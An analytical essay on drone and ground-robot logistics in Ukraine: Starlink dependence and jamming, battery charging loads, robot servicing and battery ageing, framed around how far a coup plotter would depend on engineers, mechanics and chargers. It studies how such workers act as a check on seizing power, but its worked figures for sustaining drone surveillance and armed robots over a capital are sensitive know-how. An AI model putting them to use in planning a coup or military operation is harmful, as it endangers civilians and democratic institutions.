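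Ukraine depends on the same company. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone brigade, told the September forum that without a replacement for Starlink, many strike crews could at some point lose their effectiveness. Russia has also learned to jam Starlink locally. In July 2026 Beskrestnov said Ukraine had found about ten Russian systems, each able to disrupt it over some 20 square kilometres (Mediafax's *Rusia își adaptează apărarea împotriva atacurilor cu drone ucrainene prin bruiaj Starlink*). Ukrainian troops destroyed one within hours of finding it.

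### A few engineers against many mechanics

Engineers who stop writing updates are in a much weaker position than a service provider, which can shut off a terminal at once. A drone that misses an update flies as well as before until an opponent learns to jam it. On most of the estimates above, that takes weeks or months, and by then the coup will have succeeded or failed. Engineers could act as quickly as a provider only if they could disable the drones remotely, or if the drones would not start without a code the engineers controlled.

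How hard it is to do without a small group also depends on how its members share the work. Suppose a plotter has five engineers, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If he needs all five, the chance that at least one refuses is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). If any one of them could do the job alone, all five would have to refuse to stop it, a 0.03 per cent chance (0.2^5).

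Suppose instead that he has a hundred mechanics, each with the same 20 per cent chance of refusing, and can manage without 40 of them. On average 20 would refuse, and the chance that more than 40 do is well under one in ten thousand. Five irreplaceable engineers are therefore a far greater obstacle than a hundred interchangeable mechanics. But real mechanics would influence each other, which makes a mass refusal more likely than this estimate. It is also easier to bribe or threaten five engineers than the sixty mechanics he needs, and engineers in a distant office may not know what their software is for.

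A foreign provider is harder to threaten, but it may not act in time. After the train attack, SpaceX took about four days to impose the speed limit and nine to disconnect unregistered terminals. By then, Russia had been using the terminals for well over a year. A second restriction could be much faster now that the register exists.

SpaceX runs the network, but Ukraine's government decides which terminals the register lists as legitimate. In a country with such a system, a plotter who controlled the defence ministry could keep his own terminals on the register and remove those of units that opposed him. The company could refuse to apply his changes, but it would have to decide within hours which of two rival governments to believe. Until it decided, its veto could help the plotter.

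A plotter may not need the satellite provider, because satellite links matter most over long distances and a government district is small enough for ordinary radio. Schwennesen also describes Ukrainian drones that use commercial mobile networks, which usually work best in a capital. The network's operator could disconnect a plotter's drones by cutting off mobile data, but it would have to cut off everybody else in the area too.

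### When the other side cannot jam

Jamming makes frequent updates necessary. Protesters have no jammers, so a plotter could fly the same drones with the same software against them for months. His technicians would still have to fix faults and fit new parts when old ones ran out, but they wouldn't have to redesign the radio every few weeks. He would therefore need his radio engineers less than Ukraine's experience suggests.

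Loyal army units would be harder for the plotter to defeat. They may own the same radios as his forces, and their technicians may know how his drones are set up, so they could start jamming without the weeks of listening that a foreign enemy needs. But they would have to bring working jammers and willing crews into the capital before the coup was decided. If the plotter had fibre-optic drones with a reach of 20 kilometres, the jammers would not stop them.

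## Charging batteries for a brigade's drones

A small electric drone needs a fresh battery within an hour, while its radio can work for weeks before the enemy learns to jam it. Support crews do no other job as often as charging batteries. If the people who charge them stopped work, a fleet of quadcopters would be grounded the same day, unless someone else could take over.

### Why a bigger battery helps so little

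The battery of a Mavic 3 quadcopter stores 77 watt-hours. According to DJI, the drone's maker, the battery weighs 335.5 grams, more than a third of the whole aircraft, and lets the drone hover for 40 minutes in still air. Hovering therefore draws about 115 watts.

A larger battery adds only limited flight time, because the drone has to lift it. In simple theory, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5. A second battery would double the Mavic's energy, but it would also increase the weight from 895 to about 1,230 grams and the power needed by 61 per cent, so hovering time would rise from 40 minutes to only about 50. A third battery would add two more minutes, and a fourth would add nothing. The real aircraft could not carry even the second battery if it has the same maximum takeoff weight as its professional version, which is 1,050 grams according to the United Nations'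 *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025), a presentation for a pilot course. To hover much longer, a drone needs a battery that stores more energy per kilogram.

Battery chemistry makes some difference to how long a drone can fly. iFlight, which makes FPV drones, says one of its models flies for up to 30 minutes on an 8,000 milliampere-hour lithium-ion battery and 17 minutes on a 5,200 milliampere-hour lithium-polymer one. Lithium-polymer batteries usually store less energy per kilogram, but they can release it faster, which helps a drone carry a heavy warhead.

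Manufacturers' claims about new batteries need checking. Euromaidan Press' *Wow, send us another* reports the Ukrainian company Pawell Power's claim that its batteries are 77 per cent more efficient at the same weight, and that some drones now reach 15 to 30 kilometres instead of 3 to 5. Even if "efficient" means energy per kilogram, 77 per cent more energy cannot multiply range by five, so most of that gain must come from something else, such as better radio links. The company's director also told Kyiv Post that a two-kilogram battery of 118,000 milliampere-hours could drive a ground robot for a full day. A battery's energy is its capacity multiplied by its voltage. At 22.2 volts, a common voltage for drones, this one would hold over five times as much energy per kilogram as a good lithium-ion battery. The company has probably added up the capacities of the individual cells, in which case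 the battery holds about 440 watt-hours. That is an average of 18 watts over a day, so the robot would have to be parked for most of the day.

### Four kinds of battery

The table gives typical battery energies, based on figures from makers and dealers. The Ukrainian shop Flash Army sells an 8,000 milliampere-hour battery for FPV drones, and ReadyMadeRC lists one of 10,000. The bomber in the table is the Ukrainian Kazhan, which carries two batteries, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Platforms for Civilian & Defense Applications*.

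Battery capacity is harder to establish for ground robots. SpetsTechnoExport's *Droid TW-12.7*, a data sheet for an armed Ukrainian robot, lists a top speed of seven kilometres an hour and a range of up to 25 kilometres, or about three and a half hours of driving, but no battery capacity. The last row therefore uses standard military vehicle batteries that their makers also offer for robots. The smaller battery is described in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Specialist Battery Solutions for Commercial & Military UAVs & Unmanned Systems*, and the larger in Defense Advancement's *High-Capacity 6T Military Vehicle Battery Announced*.

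| Machine | Battery | Energy | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance quadcopter | One, Mavic 3 | 77 Wh | 230 Wh |
| FPV drone | One | About 175 to 222 Wh | 243 Wh (larger battery) |
| Heavy bomber drone | Two, Kazhan | About 3,200 to 4,400 Wh | Not given |
| Ground robot | One military vehicle battery | 2,142 to 4,400 Wh | 86 to 157 Wh |

These batteries run at different voltages, from 15.4 volts for the Mavic to about 25 for the vehicle batteries, so a unit with all four machines needs several kinds of charger.

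### Charging time, cold and wear

DJI's 65-watt charger takes about 96 minutes to fill a Mavic battery that the drone can empty in 40, mainly because the drone draws power faster than the charger supplies it. Chargers also slow down towards the end to avoid overcharging the cells.

The cells themselves set a limit as well. During charging, lithium ions have to work their way into the graphite of one electrode. If they arrive too fast, some settle on the surface as metal, which permanently reduces the battery's capacity and can eventually cause a short circuit. GetFPV sells a Ukrainian-made battery that can deliver 180 amps but lists a charging current of only 6. At those currents it would empty in five minutes and take two and a half hours to fill. (The same listing also advertises much faster charging, so 6 amps may be a cautious figure.)

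With enough power, a crew can recharge batteries as fast as a drone drains them. A battery for DJI's heavy delivery drone stores 1,984 watt-hours and accepts up to 5,700 watts, so it could charge in well under half an hour. The unloaded drone can hover for 29 minutes on two of these batteries, according to the dealer Dr. Drone. Charging both at the maximum rate would require more than 11 kilowatts at the launch site.

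Cold restricts charging more than flying. DJI cuts the delivery drone's charging rate by 60 per cent when the battery is between 5 and 15°C, and does not allow a Mavic battery to charge below 5°C. Dan Energy, another manufacturer, lets its drone battery discharge at −20°C but charge only above freezing. A crew can therefore fly in weather so cold that it has to take its batteries indoors or warm them before charging. Warming them takes little power. The charging station in DJI's *Matrice 30 Series User Manual* uses about 30 watts to warm batteries and up to 525 watts to charge them.

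Cold also shortens flights by lowering the battery's voltage, as a Ukrainian drone commander explains in RBC-Ukraine's *Why Ukrainian drones can brave freezing temperatures* (2026). An American brigade flying in Germany in the winter of 2025 found that freezing weather could halve flight times. Halving flight times hardly changes the energy a drone uses in a day if it still draws the same power, but the crew has to change twice as many batteries.

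In a war, most drone batteries would be lost long before they wore out, though spares also age in storage. Dan Energy rates its battery for 1,000 cycles at 80 per cent discharge, whereas Magyar's Birds lost a Mavic every 80 to 87 flights in 2024, presumably with its battery. Crash damage is more serious than wear because a dented cell can overheat and set fire to the ones beside it. One of the first things a newcomer has to learn is therefore to discard dented or swollen batteries and charge the rest well away from explosives.

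### One quadcopter in the air for a day

Keeping one Mavic over a government district for 24 hours takes about 41 battery charges (1,440 minutes ÷ 35) if the crew lands it after 35 minutes each time to leave a small reserve. At 77 watt-hours per charge, the total is 3.2 kilowatt-hours. This ignores the energy left in each battery at landing and the energy lost in charging, which roughly cancel. A diesel generator at a sensible load produces about three kilowatt-hours per litre, so a day of continuous watching takes about a litre of fuel.

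The crew needs five batteries, rather than 41, and three chargers. Each battery flies for 35 minutes and takes 96 minutes to charge, so while one is in the air, three have to be charging, and the fifth is kept ready. One DJI charging hub is not enough, because it charges three batteries one after another. For unbroken coverage, the crew also needs a second drone, which takes off before the first one lands.

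If each battery change takes five minutes, including checking the propellers and putting the old battery on charge, the work takes 3.4 person-hours a day. But someone has to be awake to do it every 35 minutes, so a crew with one drone needs at least two people working in shifts, who spend most of their time waiting. One person could in principle serve seven drones that landed at five-minute intervals.

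These numbers change quickly with distance. If the drone needs ten minutes to reach its post and ten to return, it has only 15 minutes there, and the crew needs 96 flights and 7.4 kilowatt-hours a day. A plotter who launched from a roof next to the ministry would avoid most of the extra flying.

### A brigade's daily charge

A brigade's total depends on what it flies. The next table assumes 20 posts where quadcopters keep watch around the clock, 83 FPV drones a day (the 2,500 a month that OSW thinks a brigade could use), 50 bomber flights, and ten ground robots that each use two of the smaller batteries. Changing batteries takes five minutes for the small drones and ten for the large machines.

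| Machines | Charges per day | Energy | Handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopters | 820 | 63 kWh | 68 hours |
| FPV drones | 83 | 15 kWh | 7 hours |
| Heavy bombers | 50 pairs | 160 kWh | 8 hours |
| Ground robots | 10 pairs | 43 kWh | 2 hours |
| Total | | 281 kWh | 85 hours |

Seven people working 12 hours a day could do all this if the machines were close together. That is about half the workshop staff needed to prepare the same 83 FPV drones at the pace of the Euromaidan workshop. The quadcopters take most of the labour, but the bombers use most of the energy, because one bomber flight uses as much as a quadcopter does in a day. A plotter would therefore need more workers if the main aim was to watch a city, and more fuel if it was to bomb it.

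Charging the batteries takes about 94 litres of diesel a day, which fits in five 20-litre cans. A generator running far below its capacity might produce only one kilowatt-hour per litre, which would triple the amount, but a pickup could still carry it.

However much fuel it has, the brigade also needs 2,500 new batteries a month for its FPV drones, because each battery is lost with its drone. The founder of Pawell Power, a battery maker, told Euromaidan Press that his company could cover over 80 per cent of the needs of the whole Zaporizhzhia front. If so, a strike by his workers could leave units there short of batteries within weeks. But Kyiv Post found dozens of competing makers, and the founder says he uses only materials anyone can buy.

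### Power near the front

Ukrainian drone crews generally bring their own power sources. The commander of a unit near Pokrovsk told the Pulitzer Center that operators at a position need a generator, a Starlink terminal and an EcoFlow power station, a large portable battery with ordinary sockets. All of this equipment has to stay connected for the operators to work.

The power station lets a crew run the generator for a few hours and then switch it off, so the generator's noise and heat don't give the position away. Behind the front, a crew can fill the power station from the grid between outages. A two-kilowatt-hour power station would recharge about 22 Mavic batteries after energy losses, enough for nearly 13 hours of flying. Crews can also charge batteries from a vehicle. DJI sells a car charger that fills a battery in 96 minutes, the same as the mains charger, and three car chargers could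 keep a quadcopter in the air all day.

The operators seem to do most of this charging themselves, since the equipment is beside them and they can do it between flights. Donors still provide some of the equipment. In January 2026 the Achilles drone unit received 120 charging hubs bought with donations made through a government app, according to UNITED24's *Thanks to Your Support, the Achilles Unit Has Received 120 Charging Hubs* (2026).

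Getting fuel and charged batteries to the position is far more dangerous than charging the batteries. The same commander near Pokrovsk said drones had destroyed 14 of his unit's vehicles in a short period, and that his people now try not to drive to their positions. Such a crew can run out of power even when there is plenty of diesel a few kilometres away.

Ground robots have a similar shortage. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps says there is "never enough" battery charge, and that the main remedies are larger batteries or two to four batteries per robot. Both add weight, and someone has to bring the extra batteries forward.

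### What American brigades found

Defense One's *How two units are learning from each other* (2024) describes a programme in which the US Army gave three infantry brigades dozens of drones and other new equipment to try out in 2024. Exercises by these brigades and later ones tested battery charging, but not with supply trucks under fire.

McLachlan and Goodson (2025), in *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy*, collected lessons from two of the three brigades. In the 101st Airborne Division's brigade, generators of 15 and 30 kilowatts often ran at less than 10 per cent of their capacity, wasting fuel and making noise to power a few radios and chargers. The 25th Infantry Division's brigade tried storing the power in batteries. Its battalion headquarters then ran their generators for only six hours a day, and small teams worked for 56 to 96 hours on one battery module, without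 a generator or a vehicle. McLachlan and Goodson want the Army to treat electricity as its own class of supply, which may have influenced what they reported, but none of these results seems implausible.

The third brigade, from the 10th Mountain Division, took more than 150 drones to the winter exercise in Germany. Its commander, Colonel Joshua Glonek, says in Defense One's *Chilling effects* (2025) that the first job after every landing was to take out the batteries and charge them. He asked for more generating capacity closer to the front. In November 2025 an armoured brigade at Fort Irwin, California, charged its C100 drones from a separate battery system, photographed by Williams in *Black Jack brigade conducts NTC rotation 26-02* (2025).

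For an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, another brigade of the 101st fitted its light squad vehicles with inverters so that every squad could charge batteries without towing a generator. Inverters turn a vehicle's direct current into the alternating current of a wall socket. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, still wanted hybrid generators of up to 10 kilowatts, as Defense One's *Could the Army's light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?* (2026) reports. He also wanted longer-lasting batteries, so that soldiers would have fewer to charge and carry.

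Some brigades wanted more generators while others barely used the ones they had, because the generators were too large and in the wrong places. A single 15-kilowatt generator could supply all 281 kilowatt-hours in the table above if every drone were charged there, but the drones are spread over many positions, each of which needs a little power.

In the remarks that Defense One reported, neither colonel complained of having too few people to do the charging or mentioned incompatible batteries, although a brigade with many models of drone must have had some. McLachlan and Goodson write that soldiers assembled the 25th Division's colour-coded equipment in the field with minimal instruction and no technical support.

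### Power, labour and a coup

In Ukraine and in the American exercises, getting energy to the right place was harder than finding people to charge the batteries. Charging takes many hours in total, but it is easy to teach, and a pilot can do it between flights.

Who controls the supply of electricity depends on how an army organises charging. McLachlan and Goodson propose a central point in each brigade that would send out charged battery modules every 48 to 72 hours. If its staff stopped work, command posts across the brigade would begin to run short within two or three days, which might be soon enough to matter in a coup. Under Bell's arrangement, nobody outside a squad could cut off its electricity in this way, because each squad can recharge from its own engine until the fuel runs out.

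A coup plotter in a capital could charge drone batteries more easily than a crew at Pokrovsk, because he could draw the 281 kilowatt-hours he needs from the mains. That is about what 28 homes use in a day, at ten kilowatt-hours each. The grid operator could cut power to his district, but his opponents' offices would probably lose power too, and he could switch to charging from generators and cars.

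Taking the batteries away would hurt the plotter more than refusing to charge them. The 20 quadcopter posts need five batteries each, and all 100 weigh 34 kilograms, so two technicians could carry them out of the gate in rucksacks. Until the plotter found replacements of the right model, he could not fly quadcopters over those posts, even if he had chargers, electricity and willing pilots.

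## Ukraine's ground robots and the machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days

A quadcopter uses power the whole time it keeps watch, but a parked ground robot uses very little, so it can guard a post for days between battery changes. In the best-known case, a Ukrainian unit claims one robot with a machine gun kept Russian troops away from a crossroads for 45 days in 2025. A crew serviced and reloaded it every two days.

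### The 45-day mission

The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle from the Ukrainian company DevDroid. It carries an American M2 Browning heavy machine gun with up to 300 rounds and costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. It belonged to NC13, a company specialising in armed ground robots within the Third Army Corps's 3rd Assault Brigade. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, used it to replace an infantry team.

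The operator worked about 10 kilometres away while aerial drones watched the area, a corps spokesperson told Washington Technology. When the drones detected Russian soldiers moving, the operator received a signal and fired the gun. Russian groups also tried to get through in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones could see little. The robot's fire stopped them each time, according to Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, which summarises a report in The Telegraph. In such weather, the operator must have relied on the robot's own cameras.

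Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* gives the fullest account of the servicing. Every two days the robot left its post for a crew sheltering about four kilometres from the line of contact. The crew serviced the gun, restocked the ammunition and recharged the battery, which took about four hours. The unit later bought extra battery packs at its own expense and cut the time to two hours.

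Zinkevych did not give the size of this crew. Three people is a reasonable guess, since two can lift the 38-kilogram gun while a third works on the batteries. A crew of three would have spent at most 264 person-hours on the 22 services, or about six a day.

The mechanics were probably closer to the robot, and to the Russians, than its operator was. If the mechanics had stopped work, the operator would have had to find someone else to go forward within two days, and possibly much sooner, because a robot under heavy attack could run out of ammunition long before its battery ran down. An M2 fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so 300 rounds last about 36 seconds of continuous fire.

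### How reliable the account is

All these details come from Zinkevych, the corps or DevDroid, which sells the robot. UNN's *A ground drone of the Third Army Corps held a position* traces the December announcement to the corps's Telegram channel. NC13 also raises money from the public for more robots, so it has a reason to make its successes sound impressive.

Sources give different dates for the mission. The corps spokesperson told Washington Technology in 2026 that it was "last summer", Business Insider puts it in December 2025, and *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) gives late 2025. December must be wrong, because *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* (Khomenko) cites reports from 15 November that describe the month-and-a-half mission as already over. The mission therefore began by 1 October at the latest. The December date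 may come from the corps's video, which the army's news agency covered on 24 December in *Our terminator* (ArmyInform, 2025).

The mission most likely began in early autumn 2025. The corps founded NC13 on 2 September 2025, and *6,000 lives saved and over 400 strikes* (2026), an article for the unit's first anniversary, lists the mission among the unit's achievements. *Ukrainian ground robots to begin full assault missions by year's end* (Shevko, 2025) reports that Zinkevych was already leading a robot platoon in the same brigade in July 2025, so a summer start is still possible.

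Zinkevych has also given two accounts of the robot's routine. He told DevDroid that it drove to the crossroads each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening. He told Business Insider that it served at several positions, wherever the local command post asked for it, and left briefly every two days. Both could be true if the robot usually spent the night hidden nearby and visited the crew every second evening. But a robot that leaves at dusk has done less than a machine-gun team that stays overnight, even if the Russians never took the crossroads.

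Such long missions seem to be unusual. In its first year, NC13 counted over 700 deployments of armed robots, lasting more than 14,000 hours in total. That is about 20 hours per deployment, with an average of 1.6 robots on duty at any time. The anniversary article also credits the unit with saving about 6,000 infantrymen's lives, which seems too high. Even if every deployment had replaced six soldiers who would otherwise have died, the total would be about 4,200.

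### Mostly supply runs

Armed robots are a small part of Ukraine's ground fleet. The whole fleet completed 7,511 missions in January 2026, 19,940 in July and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry counts in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. It completed 31,398 in October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points for these missions as well as for hits, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

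The ministry's monthly totals do not separate combat from supply, but combat probably accounts for a few per cent of missions at most. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* notes that in June the ministry reported more than 50,000 logistics and evacuation missions so far that year. The ministry's count of all missions to the end of May was 49,630, so few missions can have been anything else. UNITED24 Media puts the number of assault missions in the dozens.

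DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, estimated in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* (2026) that up to 80 per cent of missions carry supplies and 20 to 30 per cent evacuate the wounded. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 per cent. At least one of the evacuation figures must be wrong, because if a fifth of October's missions were evacuations, robots made about 6,300 of them, and Ukraine would have evacuated two million people in a month.

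### Repair and survival

In September 2026, Reuters visited NC13's workshop, a cramped garage near the front in the north-east. A mechanic with the call sign Chimera was helping to prepare a row of "Hyenas", four-wheeled robots that carry 20 kilograms of explosives into Russian dugouts. Like FPV drones, Hyenas need preparation but seldom repair. The garage also held experimental vehicles, including one with a fire hose and another with a rack for rocket launchers. The operators worked in a separate command centre.

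About a dozen soldiers build and repair ground robots in the Khartia brigade's workshop, according to the Romanian news site Fanatik, which summarises a visit by Kyiv Post. They make the frames and axles, and buy motors, batteries and electronics, often from China. They also change the controls of robots that the state or volunteers send them, and weld on metal mesh for protection. A finished robot costs about $5,500. When an attack disables one, around 90 per cent of its parts reportedly remain intact, and the soldiers can sometimes send it out again the same day.

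Some brigades now recruit technicians specifically to maintain ground robots. The 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade, for example, is advertising for a *Master Technician, UGV Maintenance* to find and fix mechanical and electrical faults. This work takes a broader range of skills than preparing FPV drones, and a newcomer who had only learned to solder could not do all of it.

Poritskyi told NV that a robot typically makes seven or eight trips before the enemy hits it, though some have completed 15 and others none. Seven or eight trips corresponds to a risk of about 13 per cent per trip. If that risk never changed, about 12 per cent of robots would survive 15 trips (0.87^15) and 13 per cent would be hit on their first, which is consistent with the range he described. The Khartia soldiers also reported that some robots last for dozens of missions and others for one.

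The robot that held the position for 45 days was never hit, according to Nasha Niva. If each trip had carried the usual risk for supply runs, its chance of surviving 22 trips to the service crew and back would have been under 5 per cent. It may have been lucky, or its route may have been safer than most.

Magyar's Birds lost one heavy bomber drone in about every 114 flights in 2024, so these drones survived far more missions than a ground robot does. But Poritskyi says such drones carry only 5 to 10 kilograms, while a robot carries 150 to 200. A robot therefore delivers 1,050 to 1,600 kilograms before it is hit, and a bomber delivers 570 to 1,140.

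Repairs can greatly reduce the number of new robots an army needs. Poritskyi says a recovered and repaired robot can make five to seven more trips. At one hit every 7.5 trips, October's missions would have used up about 4,200 robots without repairs. Ukraine wants to produce 50,000 in 2026, also about 4,200 a month, so all of them would go to replacing losses. If mechanics could repair every robot once and get six more trips from it, losses would fall to about 2,300. Actual losses would be higher than that because many wrecks stay where they are. Zinkevych refuses to risk a soldier's life to retrieve one, and sends another robot when he can.

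### Five hundred and fifty kinds of robot

Mechanics often struggle to find the right replacement parts for a broken robot. Ukrainian forces have received about 550 models from 270 domestic makers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). In the same article, Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, complained that the robots have different motors, power connectors, nuts and bolts.

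There are some good reasons for the variety. Zinkevych told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that some robots work better in rain and others in frost, and that carrying cargo, laying mines and firing a gun require different machines. He expected makers to standardise communications first, then software and electronics. Batteries, connectors, motors, wheels and tracks would take longest, because new makers keep entering the market.

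Using common parts could reduce the number of spares a workshop needs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a workshop looks after 30 robots and expects three motors to fail each week. If all the robots use the same motor, a stock of six gives the workshop a 97 per cent chance of having enough spares for the week. If there are ten models with three robots each, and each model uses a different motor, the workshop needs two spares per model, or 20 in total, for about the same chance.

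Common parts also make wrecks more useful. If ten wrecks of the same model had each lost a different tenth of their parts, mechanics could build nine working robots from them, but they could build none if the ten were incompatible models. Real wrecks would often be missing the same parts as each other, so mechanics would get fewer robots from them. An explosion under a robot, for example, probably breaks the wheels or tracks more often than the radio.

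Standardization might not speed up deliveries. Zinkevych said that a robot bought by the state usually reaches a combat unit four to eight months after its maker ships it to a warehouse, while requirements at the front change every two months. A plotter planning to occupy a capital for months would have to solve the shortage of parts, but for a three-day coup he could choose the robots that already worked and strip the others for parts.

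### Robots that supply robots

Ground robots now carry much of what other machines and their crews use. The Khartia brigade uses them to deliver fuel, ammunition and generators, and Poritskyi says they take FPV drones to pilots' positions. The fuel used to charge a quadcopter's batteries may therefore arrive on a robot that also needs people to charge its batteries and repair its motors.

People still do most of the work of loading the robots before missions and repairing them afterwards. The German broadcaster DW photographed two men loading a robot called Dream at night. The robot was hit twice on its mission, and its commander expected the mechanics to be able to repair it. Software has begun to take over some of the driving. In a mission that UA.News describes, a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, but soldiers first had to scan the route with a laser to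 build a three-dimensional model of it.

Whether a supply robot saves labour depends on what it replaces. Carrying 500 kilograms to a position by hand takes up to ten soldiers, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, and a robot can carry that load several times a night. Even with an operator, two loaders and some of a mechanic's time, the robot needs fewer people than carrying by hand, though probably more than a pickup with its driver. Ukraine gave up the pickups because aerial drones kept destroying them, not to save labour.

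An army that depends on supply robots must also be able to supply itself without them. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that such losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's tally was only 3,213 since 2022. A coup plotter would be less exposed to this problem, because he could supply his robots by van on paved streets until his opponents began attacking his vehicles.

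### Out of danger, but still needed

Zinkevych told Liuksikov that ground robots take people off the battlefield but do not replace them, because the robots still need people to control, maintain and modernise them. The table compares the robot at the crossroads with the machine-gun team it replaced, which had three or four people according to Zinkevych in dev.ua's *50% of our unit’s fighters are former SZChshnyky*. It assumes that the robot is on duty around the clock, with one operator at a time working an eight-hour shift and a service crew of three. It leaves out the aerial drone crews, who would watch over infantry too.

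| | Machine-gun team | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| People at the position | 3 to 4 | 0 |
| Operators | 0 | 3 |
| Service crew | 0 | 3 |
| Total people | 3 to 4 | 6 |
| Person-hours a day | 72 to 96 | 30 |

Using the robot takes more people than using infantry, but less than half the hours. If the infantry have a second team to relieve them, both options take about the same number of people.

The saving grows with the number of robots, because the service crew is idle most of the time. Working 12 hours a day, it could service six robots every two days if each took four hours, or 12 if each took two. Twenty robots would therefore need four crews (12 mechanics) at the slower pace, or two crews (six mechanics) at the faster one, which a few spare batteries would make possible. They would also need 60 operators in three shifts, unless each operator could watch several robots. That may already be possible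 for parked robots, since Poritskyi says the system alerts the operator when it detects heat or movement. A plotter with such a force would depend on a very small group of mechanics. He could bribe them cheaply, but if they refused to work, the force would be disabled within about two days.

The Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, Reuters reports. Zinkevych has described a similar goal for his brigade as replacing a third of its personnel "on the battlefield", which doesn't specify how many of them would move to repairing robots or operating them remotely. The target looks ambitious for armed robots. If the corps had 1,500 infantry in forward positions, replacing 500 of them with machine-gun robots would take about 140 robots on duty at once, nearly 90 times the average number NC13 had on duty in its first year. The target would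 be easier to reach if the corps also counted soldiers who no longer have to carry supplies.

Zinkevych sometimes blurs the difference between sparing soldiers work and sparing them danger. He told dev.ua that a battalion moves up to a tonne of supplies a night, and that carrying 800 kilograms of it by hand, at 20 kilograms each, would take 41 or 42 infantrymen (the correct figure is 40). He counted these as lives saved every night, although most of them would have survived the walk. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines without infantry in the autumn of 2026, and that Russian drones defeated them. No soldiers crossed the open ground, but if each robot had its own operator, at least 28 people took part.

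Operators may soon work much further from the front. Zinkevych and his interviewer discussed a plan by another drone unit, Achilles, to move its operators to somewhere like Kyiv in 2026 and leave its engineers near the front. Zinkevych thought the plan was realistic. The engineers would then be the only members of the unit who could physically reach the machines. They could disable the machines by hand, but they would also be within range if an operator turned the guns on them.

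NC13's recruitment suggests how a commander might keep such people loyal. About half its soldiers had gone absent without leave from other units. Zinkevych said one of them had left because of a bad commander, and was now content because he had training, pay and proper leave. Men like him have shown that they will desert an officer they distrust. They may also feel more loyalty to the officer who gave them a second chance than to the army they left, which would help that officer if he planned a coup.

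A coup plotter with armed robots would still need infantry for some tasks. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that the robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as soldiers can. A few robots could block the roads to a ministry for two days before needing maintenance, but people would have to go inside to arrest the minister.

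## Drones in storage: ageing batteries and outdated designs

A parked ground robot can guard a road for two days before it needs a crew, but a drone may sit in a crate for years. If the drone still flies when a coup plotter needs it, he will need little help from his current support crew, because earlier workers have already done most of the support work.

In storage, batteries lose capacity, rubber seals harden, grease dries out in bearings, motors and connectors corrode, and some explosives slowly break down. A small electric drone has few seals and little grease, so its battery probably decays first. A drone can also become obsolete while every part still works, if the enemy learns to jam its radio or adopts tactics its software cannot handle.

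### How a battery ages on the shelf

A lithium-ion battery ages even when nobody uses it. The electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium between the two electrodes, reacts with the graphite in one of them and leaves a thin film. The film traps lithium that would otherwise store energy. Heat speeds up the reaction, and a high charge usually does too. The film slows the reaction as it thickens, so in the simplest theory the lost capacity grows with the square root of time.

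In *A decade of insights*, Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this theory on 232 commercial cells of eight types, stored half or fully charged at 24 to 85°C for up to 13 years. One Panasonic type, half charged at 24°C, took 231 weeks to fall to 90 per cent of its original capacity. Results for the same type at 45 and 60°C would have predicted 128 weeks, so an army that relied on quick, hot tests would have thrown these batteries away two years early. Most of the cells did not follow the square-root rule either.

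Losing a tenth of its capacity would cut a Mavic's hovering time from 40 minutes to 36, which few crews would mind. Rising internal resistance may matter more, because it lowers the battery's voltage under a heavy load, and an FPV drone carrying a warhead draws a lot of current. Lam and colleagues found that capacity and resistance often changed in different ways, so a technician who measures only capacity could pass a battery that fails at takeoff.

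Even identical cells in identical storage aged at different rates. A drone battery has several cells in series, and the weakest one limits the rest. If 5 per cent of cells have become weak, a six-cell battery has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one weak cell (1 − 0.95^6).

Stored batteries last longest if they are kept cool and about half charged. *Calendar aging of a graphite/LiFePO4 cell* reports tests of up to eight months on iron-phosphate cells, which hold less energy per kilogram than most lithium-ion types. The cells lost no capacity at 30°C but lost some at 45 and 60°C, and temperature mattered more than charge level. A cellar is therefore a much better place to store batteries than a shipping container in the sun.

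Half-charged batteries are not quite ready to use, though. Fully charging 10,000 half-charged FPV batteries would take about 1,000 kilowatt-hours and, with 100 chargers and an hour per battery, more than four days. A plotter who needed only 100 drones could charge their batteries in an hour, or fly the drones on half charge if the targets were a few streets away.

Many guided missiles avoid the problem of ageing batteries by using a reserve battery, which stays chemically inactive until launch. One common kind, the thermal battery, has a solid salt electrolyte that conducts almost no current at room temperature. At launch, a burning charge melts the salt, and the battery delivers full power almost at once, usually for a few minutes at most. Because almost nothing reacts before then, the sealed battery can sit in a missile for a decade or more without recharging.

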